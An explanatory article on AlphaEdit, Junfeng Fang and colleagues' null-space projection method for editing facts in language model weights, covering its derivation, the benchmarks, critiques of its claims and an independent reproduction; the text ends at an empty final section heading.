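# Junfeng Fang's null-space constrained knowledge editing in language models

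## How facts in a language model's weights are edited

Junfeng Fang is a machine-learning researcher who works on model editing, also called knowledge editing, which means changing a trained language model's output about chosen facts without retraining it. In *AlphaEdit* (2024), Fang, Jiang and colleagues claim that an editor can insert new facts without changing a model's other knowledge by first projecting each weight change onto directions that the other knowledge does not use. Fang and Houcheng Jiang share first authorship with six other co-authors on the paper, which lists Fang at both the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) and the National University of Singapore (NUS). NUS Computing's feature *Up-to-date AI Without the Side Effects* (2025) credits the work to the last author, Chua Tat-Seng, with collaborators from USTC, and names Fang only in the closing reference.

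AlphaEdit won one of three Outstanding Paper awards at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. According to ICLR (2025), the committee started with 36 papers that area chairs had recommended or that had exceptional scores from reviewers, and ranked the finalists on theoretical insight, practical impact, writing and experimental rigour.

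A language model takes its facts from the text of its training period. Some are wrong, and many soon go out of date. Retraining a large model to correct a few thousand facts is rarely worth the money, which is the first reason to edit its weights instead. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, edited the winners of the November 2022 US elections into a model within days of the vote. Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training on the new facts alone, is cheaper than retraining, but its effects are hard to limit to those facts. When Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on single false facts, the model learned the new answer every time but then failed nearly 90% of prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed.

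### A layer as a store of facts

In a transformer, the design behind these models, every token (a word or piece of a word) has a vector that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to the vector: the output of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward block, which works on that one vector alone. The feed-forward block multiplies its input by a first matrix $W_{in}$, applies a non-linear function $\sigma$, and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W$:

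$$k = \sigma(W_{in}\,\gamma(h + a)), \qquad v = Wk$$

Here $h$ is the vector from the layer below, $a$ is what attention adds, and $\gamma$ is a normalization. Editing methods treat $k$ as a key and $v$ as the value that $W$ returns for it. They write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Gazi University, has its headquarters in, Ankara). Fang and colleagues describe the key as encoding the subject and relation, and the value as encoding the object. Meng and colleagues instead take the key at the last token of the subject's name and average it over random preceding text. Their key therefore mostly identifies the subject, and the value has to encode the relation as well as the object.

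A matrix $W$ can store many key-value pairs exactly if the keys all have length one and are orthogonal to each other. Setting $W = \sum_i v_i k_i^T$ then gives $W k_j = v_j$, because every other term vanishes. Real keys overlap, and there are far more of them than the matrix has dimensions, so $W$ can only fit the pairs approximately, in the least-squares sense. The overlap also makes editing difficult, because adding a change $\Delta$ to $W$ shifts the output for every key $k$ by $\Delta k$, which is zero only when $k$ is orthogonal to all the rows of $\Delta$.

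The idea that feed-forward layers act as memories comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). In that paper, each neuron has its own key, which is a pattern in the input, and its own value, which is a prediction of the tokens that follow. Meng and colleagues applied the idea to a whole weight matrix, using the mathematics of linear associative memory from the 1970s. The memory view has not been established as fact, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still introduces it as "one interpretation".

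### Locate, then edit

AlphaEdit belongs to a family of methods that find the layers where a model recalls a fact and then change those layers' weights. These methods follow a three-step pattern set by ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues published in 2022.

Researchers choose which layer to edit by causal tracing, in which they run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". On the first run they record every internal vector. On the second they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's name, which usually makes the model answer wrongly. On the third they keep the noise but restore one recorded vector, at one token and one layer, and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on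 average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs (ten layers at a time) recovered as much as 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6, which is why editing methods target feed-forward layers in the middle of the model.

Few people trace each fact before editing it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) describes ROME as editing a layer chosen in advance from averaged tracing results. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, skipped tracing and used a software library's default layer. How well tracing guides editing is debatable. The 2023 paper's subtitle refers to "surprising differences" between causal localization and editing, while Meng and colleagues found that editing late layers with little causal effect worked considerably worse than editing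 the layers picked by tracing.

Once the layer is chosen, the editor looks for a value that would make the model give the new answer. It keeps the weights frozen and uses gradient descent to adjust only the layer's output vector at the subject's last token, until the model assigns high probability to the new object across a range of random preceding texts. ROME adds a penalty for changing how the model completes "[subject] is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing. The penalty doesn't always work. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to say that Microsoft developed the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

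Only then does the editor touch $W$. ROME demands that the new key $k_*$ return exactly the new value $v_*$, and among the matrices that satisfy this it takes the one that best fits the old pairs:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

$C$ is the sum of $kk^T$ over the old keys. The change is a column times a row, which is why it is called "rank one". ROME edits one fact at a time, and Meng and colleagues offered it as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to keep them up to date.

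MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands of facts at once. Requiring an exact match for each new fact does not suit a large batch, so MEMIT uses a least-squares fit instead. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the major difference between MEMIT's objective and ROME's, which imposes an equality constraint. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (the third to the eighth in GPT-J). It edits them from lowest to highest and recomputes the keys at each layer, because an edit to one layer changes the activations in every layer above it.

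### Two errors in one sum

Put the keys of the new facts side by side as the columns of a matrix $K_1$ and their target values in $V_1$. Do the same with $K_0$ and $V_0$ for the knowledge that the edit should preserve. A MEMIT-style editor then looks for the change

$$\Delta = \arg\min_{\tilde\Delta}\; \|(W+\tilde\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|(W+\tilde\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2$$

The first term is the error on the new facts and the second is the error on the preserved ones. Since $WK_0 = V_0$ before the edit, the second term is just $\|\tilde\Delta K_0\|^2$, the disturbance on the preserved keys. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(\Delta K_1 - R)K_1^T + \Delta K_0K_0^T = 0$, where $R = V_1 - WK_1$ is how far the unedited matrix misses the new values, and so

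$$\Delta = R\,K_1^T\,(K_0K_0^T + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

No one has a list of everything a model knows, so $K_0$ is a sample. Fang and colleagues describe it as 100,000 fact triples from Wikipedia. The practice comes from ROME, which takes its 100,000 keys from every token in randomly chosen Wikipedia articles, whether or not the token relates to a fact. The formula needs only the square matrix $K_0K_0^T$, which an editor can compute once per model.

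The two terms conflict wherever new keys overlap with preserved ones. MEMIT weights old knowledge against new with a number $\lambda$, set to 15,000 for GPT-J, which multiplies the average of $kk^T$ over the sample. Meng and colleagues found that raising $\lambda$ preserved more of the model's original behaviour but made edits take hold less often, while lowering it had the opposite effect. The best overall score was near 10,000. Fang and colleagues argue that editing methods favour the new facts, so the model overfits to them and its internal vectors drift from their usual distribution. AlphaEdit drops the second term and instead restricts the weight change to directions orthogonal to the preserved keys.

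A small error on preserved knowledge matters little after one edit. In sequential editing, where the same model is edited repeatedly, one fact or one batch at a time, the errors add up, because the objective penalizes each new change separately and has no term that keeps $W$ near its original value. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, tracked the decline edit by edit. With ROME, new edits kept succeeding almost every time while performance on older edits and neighbouring facts slowly declined. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, the model abruptly lost its earlier edits, its ability to take new ones, and its ability to do ordinary language tasks. MEMIT, applied to GPT-J one fact at a time, led to a similar collapse after about 1,400 edits. The collapse coincided with a jump in the distance between the edited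 layers and their original weights, and Gupta and colleagues' explanation is that the rest of the model can no longer process those layers' outputs.

The ROME-edited and MEMIT-edited models probably collapsed for different reasons. When Gupta and colleagues applied each edit that had broken the ROME-edited model to a fresh model, that single edit was enough to break it. These edits changed the layer's weights about 400 times as much as normal ones. The edit that broke the MEMIT-edited model did not break a fresh one. The MEMIT collapse is therefore better evidence that damage accumulates gradually over many edits, which is the problem AlphaEdit is designed to solve.

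Fang and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL sequentially with MEMIT. One edit changed the location of Lower Assam, a region of India, to Romania. When they then had the model continue a sentence on how to get to Lower Assam, it produced incoherent fragments such as "Mediterranean Sea. Mar S. Mar. Sea of Italy".

### How the benchmarks score an edit

Most of the evidence on editing comes from two datasets. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, has 21,919 records, each asking the editor to replace a true fact with a false one that the model initially finds unlikely. Record 1067 moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Five metrics apply to it:

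| Metric | Test on this record | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" | Glasgow is more probable than Ankara |
| Generalization | Paraphrases, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in" | Glasgow is more probable than Ankara |
| Specificity | Other subjects in Ankara, such as "Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in" | Ankara is more probable than Glasgow |
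| Fluency | Free text after openings such as "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by" | Variety of two- and three-word sequences, measured as entropy; repetition lowers it |
| Consistency | The same kind of free text | Similarity of its vocabulary to Wikipedia text associated with the new answer |

Efficacy, generalization and specificity are weaker tests than their names suggest. Each compares two candidate answers and ignores the rest of the vocabulary, so an edited model can pass on efficacy even if its answer is neither Glasgow nor Ankara. A model that outputs noise will rank each candidate higher about half the time, so it scores about 50%. Unedited GPT-J scores only 15.2% on efficacy because it usually ranks the true answer higher, so ruining the model can triple its score. In Meng and colleagues' test of 10,000 ROME edits in a row, GPT-J ended with 50.2% on efficacy, 50.4%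 on generalization and 50.2% on specificity, while its consistency fell from 29.4 to 3.3. A reader who saw only the efficacy score might conclude that half the edits had worked.

ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is a set of questions with true answers, and its scoring is stricter. For the question "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", an edit passes on efficacy only if 1958 is the model's top answer out of everything it could output, so guessing gains almost nothing. The same rule applies to a rephrased question for generalization and to an unrelated question for specificity, here about the date a walk-off ended. ZsRE has no fluency or consistency score. After 10,000 sequential ROME edits on ZsRE facts, GPT-J scored 21.0% on efficacy, below its unedited 26.4%, and 0.9% on specificity.

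ZsRE also has weaknesses. Meng and colleagues judged its specificity questions a poor test for damage because they are so remote from the edited subject. Unedited GPT-2 XL answers only 24.2% of them correctly, so a score in the twenties can mean that nothing has changed. Gupta and colleagues raised a more basic doubt about the question format. When they edited facts into a model as questions and answers, then prompted it with the start of a plain sentence, about 70% of the successful edits failed to appear. For example, an edited model answered "Harvard University" when asked which college Herb Pomeroy attended, but completed a sentence about the same fact with Oxford.

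## The null-space projection and what it guarantees

AlphaEdit rules out some weight changes entirely, instead of trading off new facts against preserved ones as MEMIT does. For each edited layer, Fang and colleagues compute once which directions the preserved keys occupy, then remove those directions from every edit.

The idea comes from continual learning, in which one network learns a series of tasks and should not forget how to do the earlier ones. Fang and colleagues credit Adam-NSCL, a 2021 method that projects each training step onto the null space of the features from earlier tasks, and they compute their projection the same way.

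### Deriving the edit

A weight change $\Delta$ does not change the preserved outputs exactly when $\Delta K_0 = 0$, that is, when each row of $\Delta$ is orthogonal to every preserved key. The vectors $x$ with $x^TK_0 = 0$ form the left null space of $K_0$, or "null space" for short.

$K_0$ has 100,000 columns, one for each sampled Wikipedia triple, which makes it awkward to work with. Fang and colleagues instead use $K_0K_0^T$, a square matrix with one row for each dimension of a key (14,336 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3). This matrix has the same left null space as $K_0$. If $x^TK_0 = 0$, then $x^TK_0K_0^T = 0$. Conversely, if $x^TK_0K_0^T = 0$, multiplying on the right by $x$ gives $\|K_0^Tx\|^2 = 0$, so $x^TK_0 = 0$.

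The next step is to decompose this matrix into orthonormal eigenvectors $u_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of the preserved keys along $u_i$, so an eigenvalue of zero means that no preserved key points even slightly in that direction. Real eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero. Fang and colleagues therefore discard the eigenvectors with eigenvalues above 0.01 and keep the rest as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$. The projection matrix is

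$$P = \hat U\hat U^T$$

Multiplying a weight change by $P$ on the right keeps the part of each row that lies along the kept directions and removes the rest. If the eigenvalues for those directions are exactly zero, then $\tilde\Delta PK_0 = 0$ for any $\tilde\Delta$.

With that protection in place, the preservation term in MEMIT's objective has nothing left to do, and Fang and colleagues drop it. They add a ridge term, which penalizes the overall size of the change, and a term for the keys $K_p$ of facts edited earlier. With $D = \tilde\Delta P$ for the projected change and, as before, $R = V_1 - WK_1$ for the shortfall on the new facts, the objective becomes:

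$$\min_{\tilde\Delta}\; \|R - DK_1\|^2 + \|D\|^2 + \|DK_p\|^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives AlphaEdit's weight change. Below it is the corresponding MEMIT formula for sequential editing:

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^TP\,(K_pK_p^TP + K_1K_1^TP + I)^{-1}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = RK_1^T\,(K_pK_p^T + K_1K_1^T + K_0K_0^T)^{-1}$$

Fang and colleagues describe the projection as one extra line of code. $P$ does not depend on the new facts, so it can be computed once and reused for all later edits to the same model, though computing it can be slow. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) needed 10.8 hours on one GPU to prepare AlphaEdit for Llama 3. Each batch of 100 edits then took a little over three minutes.

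AlphaEdit's formula has $P$ in the middle and an inverse at the end, so it is not obvious that the result still gives zero on $K_0$. Write $M = K_pK_p^T + K_1K_1^T$. Since $(I+PM)P = P + PMP = P(I+MP)$, it follows that

$$P(I+MP)^{-1} = (I+PM)^{-1}P$$

The weight change is therefore equal to $RK_1^T(I+PM)^{-1}P$, which ends in $P$, and so $\Delta K_0 = 0$.

The formula also needs $I + MP$ to have an inverse, and the proof of this in the paper's appendix contains a mistake. Fang and colleagues reason that $MP$ must be positive semidefinite because $M$ and $P$ both are (meaning that $x^TAx$ is never negative for either matrix $A$), but the product of two such matrices need not be. For example, if $M = kk^T$ with $k = (1,0,1)$ and $P$ keeps only the third coordinate, then $x = (-2,0,1)$ gives $x^TMPx = -1$. The inverse still exists, because $MP$ has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix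 $PMP$, which is positive semidefinite, so all eigenvalues of $I + MP$ are at least 1.

### A worked example

Suppose keys have three dimensions and values have one. The preserved keys are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and $W = [2,3,1]$, so their outputs are 2 and 3. The new fact has key $(1,0,1)$ and target 5, but $W$ maps this key to 3, which is 2 too low.

The smallest weight change that makes up the shortfall is $[1,0,1]$. It raises the new fact's output to 5 but also changes the first preserved output from 2 to 3, because the new key overlaps with that preserved key. AlphaEdit can change only the third coordinate, and its formula gives $[0,0,1]$. This changes neither preserved output and raises the new fact's output to 4, which is 1 short because of the ridge term. With a ridge weight of $\lambda$ instead of 1, the output is $3 + 2/(1+\lambda)$, which approaches 5 as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

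A second edit, with key $(0,1,1)$ and target 1, can also use only the third coordinate. The first fact requires that coordinate's weight to be 3 and the second requires it to be $-2$, so no value satisfies both. AlphaEdit's compromise is a change of $-4/3$.

| Weights | Key (1,0,0), keep at 2 | Key (0,1,0), keep at 3 | Key (1,0,1), target 5 | Key (0,1,1), target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: [2, 3, 1] | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
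| Smallest unconstrained edit: [3, 3, 2] | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| First AlphaEdit edit: [2, 3, 2] | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Second AlphaEdit edit: [2, 3, 0.67] | 2 | 3 | 2.67 | 3.67 |

The preserved outputs do not change, but the second fact moves only part of the way to its target and lowers the first from 4 to 2.67. AlphaEdit cannot change the output at all for a fact with the key $(1,1,0)$, because that key lies entirely in the span of the preserved directions and $P$ reduces it to zero.

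MEMIT's formula does better on the first edit, giving $[0,0,2]$, which reaches 5 and disturbs nothing. When some direction is completely free and the new key has a component along it, minimizing the sum of the two errors already makes both zero. The argument for projecting must therefore be based on real keys, where no direction is completely free.

### What the proof covers

The proof covers a single weight matrix and a fixed set of keys $K_0$ with an exact null space. For those keys, the matrix returns the same outputs after an edit as before. The same is true for any linear combination of those keys. Every edit is multiplied on the right by the same projection matrix $P$, so the sum of any number of edits also leaves these outputs unchanged.

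Fang and colleagues make a broader claim in the abstract, where they write that they prove "the output of post-edited LLMs remains unchanged" for queries about preserved knowledge. This follows from the equation only if the sampled keys represent the knowledge worth keeping, a null space cut off at 0.01 is close enough to an exact one, and a model's answers stay the same whenever one matrix's outputs do. They later add that facts from previous edits also remain unaffected. The formula does not guarantee this even when the null space is exact, as the worked example shows, and in practice it depends on how much room the null space leaves for the edits.

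### Keys outside the sample

The guarantee does not cover keys outside the span of the sample. Suppose the model in the worked example also held a fact with key $(0,0,1)$, which the sample missed. The projected edit would change that key's output from 1 to 2, just as the unconstrained edit would. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, therefore call the guarantee local to one snapshot of preserved knowledge.

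A bigger sample would help protect facts about other subjects, but not other facts about the same subject. AlphaEdit, like MEMIT, takes the key from the last token of the subject's name, before the relation appears, so "Gazi University is headquartered in" and "Gazi University was founded in" produce the same key. If $K_0$ contained this key and the null space were exact, no edit could change the model's answer about the headquarters. If $K_0$ omits the key, the edit changes the layer's output for both prompts.

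The new value must then change the headquarters while leaving the founding date intact, and the projection does not affect how well it does this. CounterFact's specificity score would not detect damage to other facts about the same subject, because it tests only other subjects.

### How null is the null space?

With 100,000 keys in 14,336 dimensions, an exact null space would be a coincidence. The threshold of 0.01 replaces it with directions that the preserved keys use only weakly, and this turns the equation into a bound. An edit that uses only directions with eigenvalues up to 0.01 satisfies

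$$\|\Delta K_0\|^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i\|\Delta u_i\|^2 \le 0.01\,\|\Delta\|^2$$

The squared disturbance is at most a hundredth of the squared size of the edit. The strength of this guarantee depends on the scale of $K_0K_0^T$. As written, the matrix is a sum over all the sampled keys, so the bound covers their total disturbance.

The code probably uses an average instead. David Bau, who co-wrote the ROME and MEMIT papers, has published a library for such statistics, *Running stats objects for pytorch*, under the username davidbau. Its second-moment routine averages $kk^T$ over the keys. MEMIT's weighting also applies to an average, and AlphaEdit, which adds one line to MEMIT, presumably uses the same average.

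If so, the same threshold is far more permissive. It now bounds the average disturbance per key, so over 100,000 keys the total could reach 1,000 times the squared size of the edit. A direction that only one preserved key uses would be protected only if that key's squared component along it exceeded 1,000. The projection would then protect directions that many keys share, but the features that distinguish one fact's key from the others could remain editable.

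Using the average would also make AlphaEdit looser than MEMIT in some directions. MEMIT's preservation term penalizes movement along $u_i$ in proportion to $\lambda_i$. AlphaEdit blocks movement in directions with eigenvalues above the threshold and applies the same ridge penalty to all the others. With MEMIT's weight of 15,000 for GPT-J, the penalty per squared unit of movement in a direction with an average eigenvalue of 0.01 is 150, compared with 1 in AlphaEdit.

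Measurements on real models fit this reading. Yang and colleagues found that only a few dozen directions exceeded the threshold in the default projector for Llama 3, so $P$ was almost the identity matrix. A sum over 100,000 keys would have made every eigenvalue 100,000 times larger and probably put many more directions above the threshold. They then switched off the projector without changing the ridge term. For most of the range of ridge weights they tried, the efficacy, generalization and specificity curves nearly coincided with AlphaEdit's.

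Yang and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit's stability comes mainly from the ridge term. That makes sense given the bound, in which the disturbance depends on the size of the edit as well as on the threshold. With a ridge weight of 0.00001, the edits grew by many orders of magnitude over the sequence, even with the projector. At 0.001 and above, they stayed bounded.

Even so, the projector may well improve specificity by two or three points. Yang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on about 1,000 CounterFact edits on Llama 3 with a ridge weight of 0.001, and it scored 74.95% on specificity. A plain ridge penalty with no projector, which they ran as a control for their own method, scored 72.22%. Efficacy was 99.90% both times. These are single runs, but AlphaEdit's specificity varied by only about 0.3 points when they reshuffled the edits.

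Lowering the threshold makes the projection stricter. When Yang and colleagues lowered it, specificity improved, but efficacy and generalization fell sharply. They attribute the drop to the deleted directions also carrying information that the new facts need, which is a milder form of the problem with the key $(1,1,0)$.

### From one matrix to the whole model

Each token in a prompt produces its own key, which the edited matrix multiplies. If all of these keys lie in the protected span, the layer's output is unchanged at every position, so the layers above receive the same inputs and the model gives the same answer. This also holds when an editor changes several layers, as Fang and colleagues do (layers 4 to 8 in Llama 3), provided each layer's protected span contains the keys that reach it. Each edited layer then leaves the inputs to the next one unchanged.

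Protecting the key at the subject's last token is not enough to protect the fact. If even one other token is unprotected, its output shifts, and attention in the layers above can carry the shift to later positions, including the last one, where the model produces its answer.

The sample must therefore include keys from every token of a passage, as ROME's does. Even then, the argument strictly holds only for the sampled passages. The description by Fang and colleagues suggests one key per fact triple, which would not be enough.

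When the null space is approximate, an edit causes small shifts at every position of every prompt. These shifts alter the keys at the next edited layer and then pass through attention and further non-linear functions, so a bound on the output of one matrix doesn't bound the final probabilities. Fang and colleagues do not derive a bound on those probabilities, but they do run experiments comparing the model's internal vectors before and after editing.

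### Room for more edits

AlphaEdit blocks changes along the directions it assigns to the original knowledge, $K_0$, but only penalizes changes to earlier edits, $K_p$. A large enough error on the new facts can outweigh that penalty. The penalty also relies on the assumption that $WK_p = V_p$, meaning that the earlier edits fully reached their targets. In the worked example, the first fact stopped at 4 instead of 5, so the penalty would hold it near 4 and nothing would correct the shortfall.

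Once the projected keys of past edits span all the free directions, any further edit must disturb at least one earlier edit. If $P$ removes only a few dozen of the 14,336 directions, there is in principle room for thousands of edits. Edits with similar keys will conflict much sooner, as the two in the example did.

Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, object that AlphaEdit's projector stays fixed while the model changes. They tracked the size of $PK_p$ over up to 10,000 edits and found that it kept growing, which tightens the penalty on each new edit. Some of this growth is automatic, because the measure adds up all past keys and can only rise as more are added. It doesn't show how much the tighter constraint harms the model.

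To fix this, Lyu and colleagues update the projector after every batch. They take the part of the latest keys that still lies in the free space, find its main directions and subtract them from $P$, so that later edits avoid them too. Subtracting all of that part's directions would protect earlier edits exactly, as with $K_0$. In practice they ignore the weakest directions, so the protection is again approximate.

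In the worked example, this update would leave no free direction after the first edit, so the first fact would stay at 4 and the second edit would be impossible. *AlphaEdit+* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead relaxes the null-space constraint so that edits that conflict with existing knowledge can still take effect.

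## What the tests of AlphaEdit found

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on Llama 3, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. They drew 2,000 facts at random from CounterFact or ZsRE and edited them into each model in 20 batches of 100. They tested seven other methods the same way, including fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT and RECT, which applies only the largest relative weight changes from each edit. The table gives some of the CounterFact scores, in per cent.

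| Method | Llama 3 efficacy | Llama 3 generalization | Llama 3 specificity | GPT-J efficacy | GPT-J generalization | GPT-J specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.85 | 10.58 | 89.48 | 16.22 | 18.56 | 83.11 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.33 | 67.79 | 46.63 | 92.15 | 72.38 | 43.35 |
| MEMIT | 65.65 | 64.65 | 51.56 | 98.55 | 95.50 | 63.64 |
| RECT | 66.05 | 63.62 | 61.41 | 98.80 | 86.58 | 72.22 |
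| AlphaEdit | 98.90 | 94.22 | 67.88 | 99.75 | 96.38 | 75.48 |

AlphaEdit's advantage depends heavily on the model. On Llama 3, AlphaEdit reaches 98.90% efficacy, while MEMIT reaches 65.65%, not far above the 50% that a model producing noise would score. On GPT-J, MEMIT reaches 98.55%, and AlphaEdit's main gain is about 12 points in specificity.

AlphaEdit still damages facts related to the ones it edits. Llama 3's specificity fell from 89.48% before editing to 67.88% after, so the projection does not protect everything the model knew. On ZsRE, where the specificity questions have little to do with the edited subject, the score barely changed (31.89% before, 32.55% after). The protection therefore seems weakest for facts that resemble the edited ones.

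Fang and colleagues tested Llama 3's general abilities on six language tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews and answering multiple-choice exam questions from a large set called MMLU. The scores stayed at their original level through 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, but were close to zero soon after 2,000 edits with the other methods.

The same team also recorded each model's internal vectors for 1,000 factual prompts, before and after 2,000 edits, and reduced them to two dimensions for plotting. With AlphaEdit, the before and after clouds of points nearly coincide, while with the other methods they move apart. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the clouds can coincide even if the points for individual prompts have moved within them.

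### Tests in the appendix

Projection barely increases editing time. AlphaEdit took 223.24 seconds to make a batch of 100 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, compared with 222.51 seconds for MEMIT.

The size of the key sample matters more. When Fang and colleagues computed the projection from a tenth of the usual sample, Llama 3's efficacy was still 95.21%, but its specificity fell from 67.88% to 56.12%. This is hard to reconcile with the control experiment in *FisherEdit*, where removing the projector altogether caused a drop of less than three points. It is also evidence against the idea that the code averages over the sample, because an average would change little with a smaller sample. A sum would shrink about tenfold and leave more directions open to editing. However, four of the six scores for GPT-2 XL are identical at a fifth and a tenth of the sample, so the table of results may contain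 copying errors.

An edit should also change the answers to questions that depend on the new fact. If Gazi University moves to Glasgow, for example, the country of its headquarters should change too. On these "multi-hop" questions, AlphaEdit scored about 5% on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, or about 9% when the model reasoned step by step. MEMIT scored about 3% and 6%. Both methods mostly change a single association without updating the facts that follow from it.

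AlphaEdit reached 96.10% success on recent Wikipedia facts from another benchmark, KnowEdit, but only after a filter removed facts that produced unusually large internal vectors in Llama 3. Fang and colleagues explain that forcing these facts into the model could destabilize it, so the projection evidently does not make such extreme edits safe.

The appendix also compares AlphaEdit with methods that store edits outside the model's weights. On Llama 3, one of these methods, GRACE, scored higher than AlphaEdit on specificity (72.23%) and almost as high on efficacy (96.72%). But its generalization was only 50.14%, so its edits often failed to carry over to paraphrases.

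### The headline percentages

In the abstract, Fang and colleagues state that one line of projection code improves most locate-then-edit methods by an average of 36.7%. In the introduction, they instead give 36.7% as AlphaEdit's gain over the best-performing baselines. When they added the projection to MEMIT, RECT and a third method, PRUNE, editing scores improved by an average of 28.24% and general ability by 42.65%. The mean of those two numbers is 35.4%, which does not match the 36.7% in the abstract.

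The paper also reports that AlphaEdit beat "the best baseline" on Llama 3 by 32.85 points in efficacy and 30.60 in generalization. These are its leads over RECT on CounterFact, but fine-tuning scored higher than RECT on both measures. AlphaEdit beat fine-tuning by 15.57 and 26.43 points. RECT was arguably the best baseline overall, because it had the best specificity of the seven baselines and fine-tuning left Llama 3 writing very repetitive text.

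The same problem affects the averages. Fang and colleagues report average gains over the best baseline of 12.54% in efficacy and 16.78% in generalization. Comparing AlphaEdit with the highest-scoring of the seven baselines on each measure, across all three models and both datasets, gives average gains of 7.8 and 10.6 points.

### An independent reproduction

In June 2026, Suresh and Hariharan repeated the main experiment with the official code, changing it only to fix software dependencies. Their efficacy, generalization and specificity scores were within about two points of the originals on all three models and both datasets. On CounterFact, for example, Llama 3 scored 99.25% for efficacy, 93.40% for generalization and 68.96% for specificity.

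An attempt to reproduce the original paper's results did not match its scores for generated text. After editing, Llama 3 scored 3.44 on consistency, compared with 32.40 in the original paper, and 569.48 on fluency, compared with 622.49. Editing cannot explain most of the gap in consistency, because the unedited model scored 3.55 in the reproduction and 24.14 in the original.

Suresh and Hariharan suspected a problem in the official code's text-generation function, which may misalign stored intermediate results when a batch contains prompts of different lengths. They switched to a standard function and ran the prompts one at a time. This brought the unedited models' consistency closer to the published values, but the edited models still wrote incoherent text. The cause could be another bug, or real damage from the editing that the other metrics don't detect. The sample outputs that Fang and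 colleagues published are grammatical, though one from the edited GPT-2 XL calls Bari "the capital of Romania" while giving directions to Lower Assam.

### Newer models

Suresh and Hariharan then tested AlphaEdit on five newer models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. On CounterFact, efficacy was 99.80% for Qwen2.5-3B, 97.45% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and 91.70% for the 1-billion-parameter version. It was only 48.85% for Phi-3 and 45.25% for Gemma-2.

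The original paper's appendix had already shown weaker results on these two families. In its tests on the older Gemma and phi-1.5, AlphaEdit beat MEMIT and RECT but scored only 67.83% and 65.12% on generalization, compared with about 94% or more on the three main models. Fang and colleagues listed testing a broader range of models as future work.

Phi-3's score is weak evidence about editing, because the unedited model already scored 46.35%. When asked to complete "The capital of France is", the model gave Paris and Berlin almost the same tiny probability (0.00014 and 0.00017), even though it wrote fluent and accurate text. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that Phi-3's fused matrices, which combine several projections into one, may cause errors in the method for locating facts. This explanation seems unlikely, because stacking matrices does not change the numbers they produce, and the output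 matrix that AlphaEdit edits is still separate.

A scoring error is a more likely explanation. Phi-3's tokenizer split the target "Paris" into two tokens, and the first appears to be a bare space. A model that normally writes the word as one token would give that space almost no probability, regardless of which city came next.

AlphaEdit failed more clearly on Gemma-2. Suresh and Hariharan found and fixed a tokenizer problem, after which the unedited model gave Paris a probability of 0.20 and Berlin 0.0001. Editing still reduced efficacy on ZsRE from 10.85% to 0.43%. They attribute this to a normalization layer that Gemma-2 applies to the feed-forward output before adding it to the token's vector. If $N$ is this normalization, the block contributes $N(Wk)$ instead of $Wk$. AlphaEdit calculates its edits as if $\Delta k$ were added directly, so the result can differ from the target for the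 new fact.

Preservation is a different matter. If $\Delta k = 0$ for a preserved key, then

$$N((W+\Delta)k) = N(Wk)$$

for any function $N$. A later normalization layer can therefore spoil an edit, but it cannot by itself undo the protection of $K_0$. Yet Gemma-2's specificity on CounterFact also fell, from 86.08% to 55.24%, so something else must have gone wrong. One possibility is that the editor kept making large changes because its edits kept missing their targets, and larger changes leak more through an approximate null space.

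The choice of key sample may also cause failure. In *Moir* (2026), AlphaEdit was stable on OLMo2 and Llama 3 with either of two samples. On Qwen3, keys from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, led to near-zero scores in school mathematics and programming, while an alternative sample kept both scores close to their original level. This fits the concern that the projection protects only the kinds of knowledge the sample represents.

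### Beyond 3,000 edits

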